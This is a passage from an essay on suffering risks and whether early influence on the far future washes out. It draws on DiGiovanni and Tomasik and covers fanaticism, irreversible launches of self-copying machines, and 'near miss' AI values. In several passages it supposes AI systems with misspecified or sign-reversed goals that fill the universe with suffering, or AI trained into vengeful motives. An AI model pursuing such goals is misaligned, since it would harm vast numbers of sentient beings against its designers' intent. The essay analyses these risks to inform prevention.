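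A harmful value can also be common in the far future even if nothing done now made it so. DiGiovanni infers from the long history of retribution that the desire for it will probably persist unless someone campaigns against it. That desire is still widespread. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in which 11 to 14 per cent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan wanted evil people to suffer unbearable pain forever, thought that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved this, and said that people should create hell if it doesn't exist. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19 to 25 per cent gave all three answers.

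DiGiovanni suggests that AI training could favour systems that want to harm others, either in revenge or unconditionally, much as evolution favoured such motives in people. But if vengefulness reappears whatever anyone does, a person who promotes it today makes little difference to how much of it there will be in a million years. The same is true of someone who opposes it, unless they can change the conditions that keep producing it.

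### Cruelty has costs

Some harmful values put their holders at a disadvantage, and even a small disadvantage compounds over time. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives several examples. Nazi Germany's nuclear programme failed partly because the regime rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". ISIS spent resources defending Dabiq, a town of no strategic value, because a prophecy named it as the site of the final battle. Fanatics also struggle to find allies, because each movement tends to regard the others as enemies and moderates as corrupt.

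The essay considers three authoritarian states clearly fanatical: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together they produce about 0.5 per cent of the world's output, while liberal democracies produce roughly 75 per cent. If fanatics' handicaps keep compounding, their prospects get worse the longer AGI takes to arrive.

But fanatics can suspend their principles when it suits them. Hitler and Stalin cooperated for almost two years, and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons. Any group that reached AGI first could also lock in its rule before its disadvantages weakened it. Even if fanatics lost the contest for the world, they might permanently keep a small share of the universe. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, 0.5 per cent would be 500 million stars.

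How much cruelty harms its perpetrators also depends on who the victims are. Other countries united against Nazi Germany, but farm animals and digital minds in a company's data centre can't form an alliance. So there is good reason to expect conquest and persecution to provoke resistance, but this gives little reason to expect the exploitation of victims who can't organize to fade.

### Harm that nobody can take back

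When an early influence fades, the suffering it has already caused is not erased. If a badly written rule causes an extra billion minds to suffer each year for 50 years, later repeal won't undo those 50 billion years of suffering. Likewise, if a good rule spares the same number of minds for 50 years and then lapses, it has still prevented as much suffering. Past harm and past relief are equally permanent, and both belong in the near-term total.

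The asymmetry appears when one lapse is enough to start something that nobody can stop. Suppose a treaty forbids sending self-copying machines to other stars, and each century there is a 5 per cent chance that it lapses and someone launches them. The treaty's supporters have to prevent this in every century, and the chance that they fail at least once in a thousand years is about 40 per cent.

Recalling the machines might be impossible. If they travel at 90 per cent of the speed of light, and pursuers leave a century later at 95 per cent, the pursuers need 1,800 years to catch up. By then the machines are 1,710 light years away and may have built copies of themselves at many stars along the route.

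Living things could spread in a similar way. DiGiovanni discusses terraforming (making other planets habitable) and directed panspermia (deliberately sending life to them). Animals that evolved there could suffer as wild animals do on Earth. Tomasik (2011) argues in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* that spreading life is easier than relieving suffering on other planets, because a small capsule of organisms is simpler to send than a probe that can look after an ecosystem. Rescuers would also have to find planets whose inhabitants could suffer, whereas we already know that life from Earth can produce animals that suffer.

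Biological harm of this kind might be easier to reverse than it seems. On Earth, about three billion years passed between the first microbes and the first animals, so later visitors to a seeded planet would have a very long time to intervene. Tomasik also thinks terraforming may not matter much, because it would take thousands of years, while digital intelligence should arrive much sooner and doesn't need habitable planets. Self-copying machines are the greater worry, since they could run suffering minds as soon as they had built computers.

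Irreversibility can protect good arrangements too. If the first machines to leave carried reliable instructions never to create minds in severe distress, those instructions would be just as hard to recall. But unlike a launch, a decision to wait can be reversed, so an early campaign for restraint is more likely to wash out than an early launch.

### What does influence fade towards?

When early influence washes out, the world ends up in the condition it would have reached anyway. Suppose 5 per cent of digital minds are in severe distress under the first AI systems' rules. The fading of those rules is good if drift and competition eventually bring that figure to 1 per cent, but disastrous if they bring it to 50 per cent. Someone could therefore be certain that today's influence will fade without knowing whether to try to prevent that.

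Most people would want human values to last, but Tomasik writes in a note to his essay on spreading values, on the website Reducing Suffering, that he doesn't know whether he wants such goal preservation. He gives preventing suffering much more weight than creating happiness, and he thinks a future that humans control might contain either more or less suffering than a more alien one.

His doubts rest partly on how large a civilisation in space could become. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik gives a probability of about 70 per cent that space settlement by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevented. This estimate leaves out happiness and the effects of any compromise between groups. Life on a planet uses a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilisation that captured much more of it could run many times as many minds, and total suffering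 would rise unless very few of them suffered.

Alien values might not be any better. Tomasik points out that an AI that cares only about making paperclips would still want to do science, which might include experiments on creatures that can feel, and would need vast numbers of intelligent machines to run its mines and factories. It would have no sympathy to restrain it. But human-inspired minds might be more likely to suffer in ways we recognise, because people tend to create things that resemble themselves. Tomasik expects some paperclip-making AIs to cause more suffering than an AI with humane values, and others less.

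The baseline also depends on who else might settle this part of space. Tomasik supposes, for illustration, that humane settlers from Earth would cause half a unit of suffering and all other settlers one unit. If there is a 50 per cent chance that competition or a rogue AI would displace humane values on Earth, settlement from Earth causes 0.75 units on average. That is less than the suffering expected without it only if the chance that aliens would otherwise come is above 75 per cent. At MacAskill's rough figure of 50 per cent, leaving space to the aliens would cause half a unit on average. The conclusion depends entirely on invented numbers, but the example shows that space might not stay empty if humans don't settle it.

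*The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that aligning powerful AI with society's current values could lock in today's moral blind spots. An AI that copied most people's current priorities would probably accept factory farming. But Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that superintelligent AI could help prevent suffering on this scale as well as cause it. A future without such an AI would therefore also lack its help.

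### Near misses

The formulas so far assume that a good influence either survives or disappears, but it might also turn into something harmful. In another essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik uses the term "near miss" for an AI whose values differ slightly, perhaps disastrously, from what people intended.

The simplest case is a reversed sign. An AI meant to maximise a measure of human values might, through one error, minimise it instead and fill the universe with the things people most want to avoid. DiGiovanni describes a harmless real example, in which a bug caused an OpenAI language model to produce as much poorly rated text as possible instead of as little. Redundant storage and checks by independent teams could catch many such errors.

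A subtler case is an AI that tries to create as many happy minds as possible but misunderstands happiness and fills space with severely depressed or anxious minds. As an example of human compassion going wrong, Tomasik cites the Buddhist custom of freeing doomed animals, which has become a trade in which hunters catch birds for people to release and sometimes catch them again.

An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would be unlikely to make any of these mistakes, because that goal has nothing to do with suffering. Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could. An AI that successfully minimised suffering could remove at most that millionth, while one with the sign of its goal reversed would create nearly all the rest. Giving an AI the goal of minimising suffering would then do more harm than good in expectation if the chance of a reversal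 were above one in a million.

Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and draws no firm conclusion from it. If the default future contained 1 per cent of all possible suffering, the goal would become harmful only if the AI's chance of a reversal exceeded 1 per cent. Near misses may also be less dangerous than they sound, because an AI with almost human values might at least know to avoid the worst kinds of agony, and one that misunderstood what feeling is might create far fewer minds that feel.

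For the same reason, more alignment research could raise the risk of near misses before lowering it. With no alignment research, an AI's goals would be nowhere near human values, and with perfect research they would match exactly, so the risk is greatest somewhere in between. Tomasik therefore suggests studying how to avoid near misses specifically, which may affect the risk more than doing more or less alignment research in general.

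Partial persistence can do harm as well as good because of near misses. Suppose a good rule could develop in 100 equally likely ways over a million years. In 95 it vanishes, in four it survives intact, and in one it becomes ten times as harmful as the original was beneficial. The expected effect is then −0.06 times the original benefit, even though the rule does harm in only one case. Tomasik thinks such reversals are less likely when human values drift than when an AI's do, because people have similar brains and instincts that rule out the worst extremes. But he says some human drift could be terrible, for instance if more of the world's elites came to believe in eternal punishment.

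### What can a consistent sceptic say?

Someone who thinks all early influence washes out can still believe that vast future suffering is very likely. They claim only that nothing people do now will change how much there is. They can also support a rule about digital minds for the sake of those who will exist over the next century or two, and treat it like any other reform whose benefits eventually end.

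People can't consistently warn that a cruel regime would last for a million years while dismissing humane institutions as temporary, unless they can explain why one would last and the other wouldn't. Even if they can, preventing a permanent cruel regime would be a lasting benefit. If an effort lowers the chance of such a regime from 2 per cent to 1.9 per cent, the gain could last as long as the regime would have, provided the danger then passes.

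A strict sceptic also can't cite near misses or self-copying machines as long-term reasons for caution, because both matter in the far future only if early events have lasting effects.

Some sceptics make an exception for extinction alone. They then need to estimate the baseline, because survival reduces long-run suffering only if a surviving civilisation would contain less of it than whatever took its place. They can do so without believing that anyone can improve the outcome. Tomasik's 70 per cent is an estimate of this kind, and taken alone it counts against settling space. But Tomasik advises people who want to reduce suffering not to fight space settlement, since they would probably fail and make enemies, and to accept it in return for stronger safeguards against suffering. A strict sceptic would have no long-term reason to make that bargain, because they would expect the safeguards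 to wash out too.
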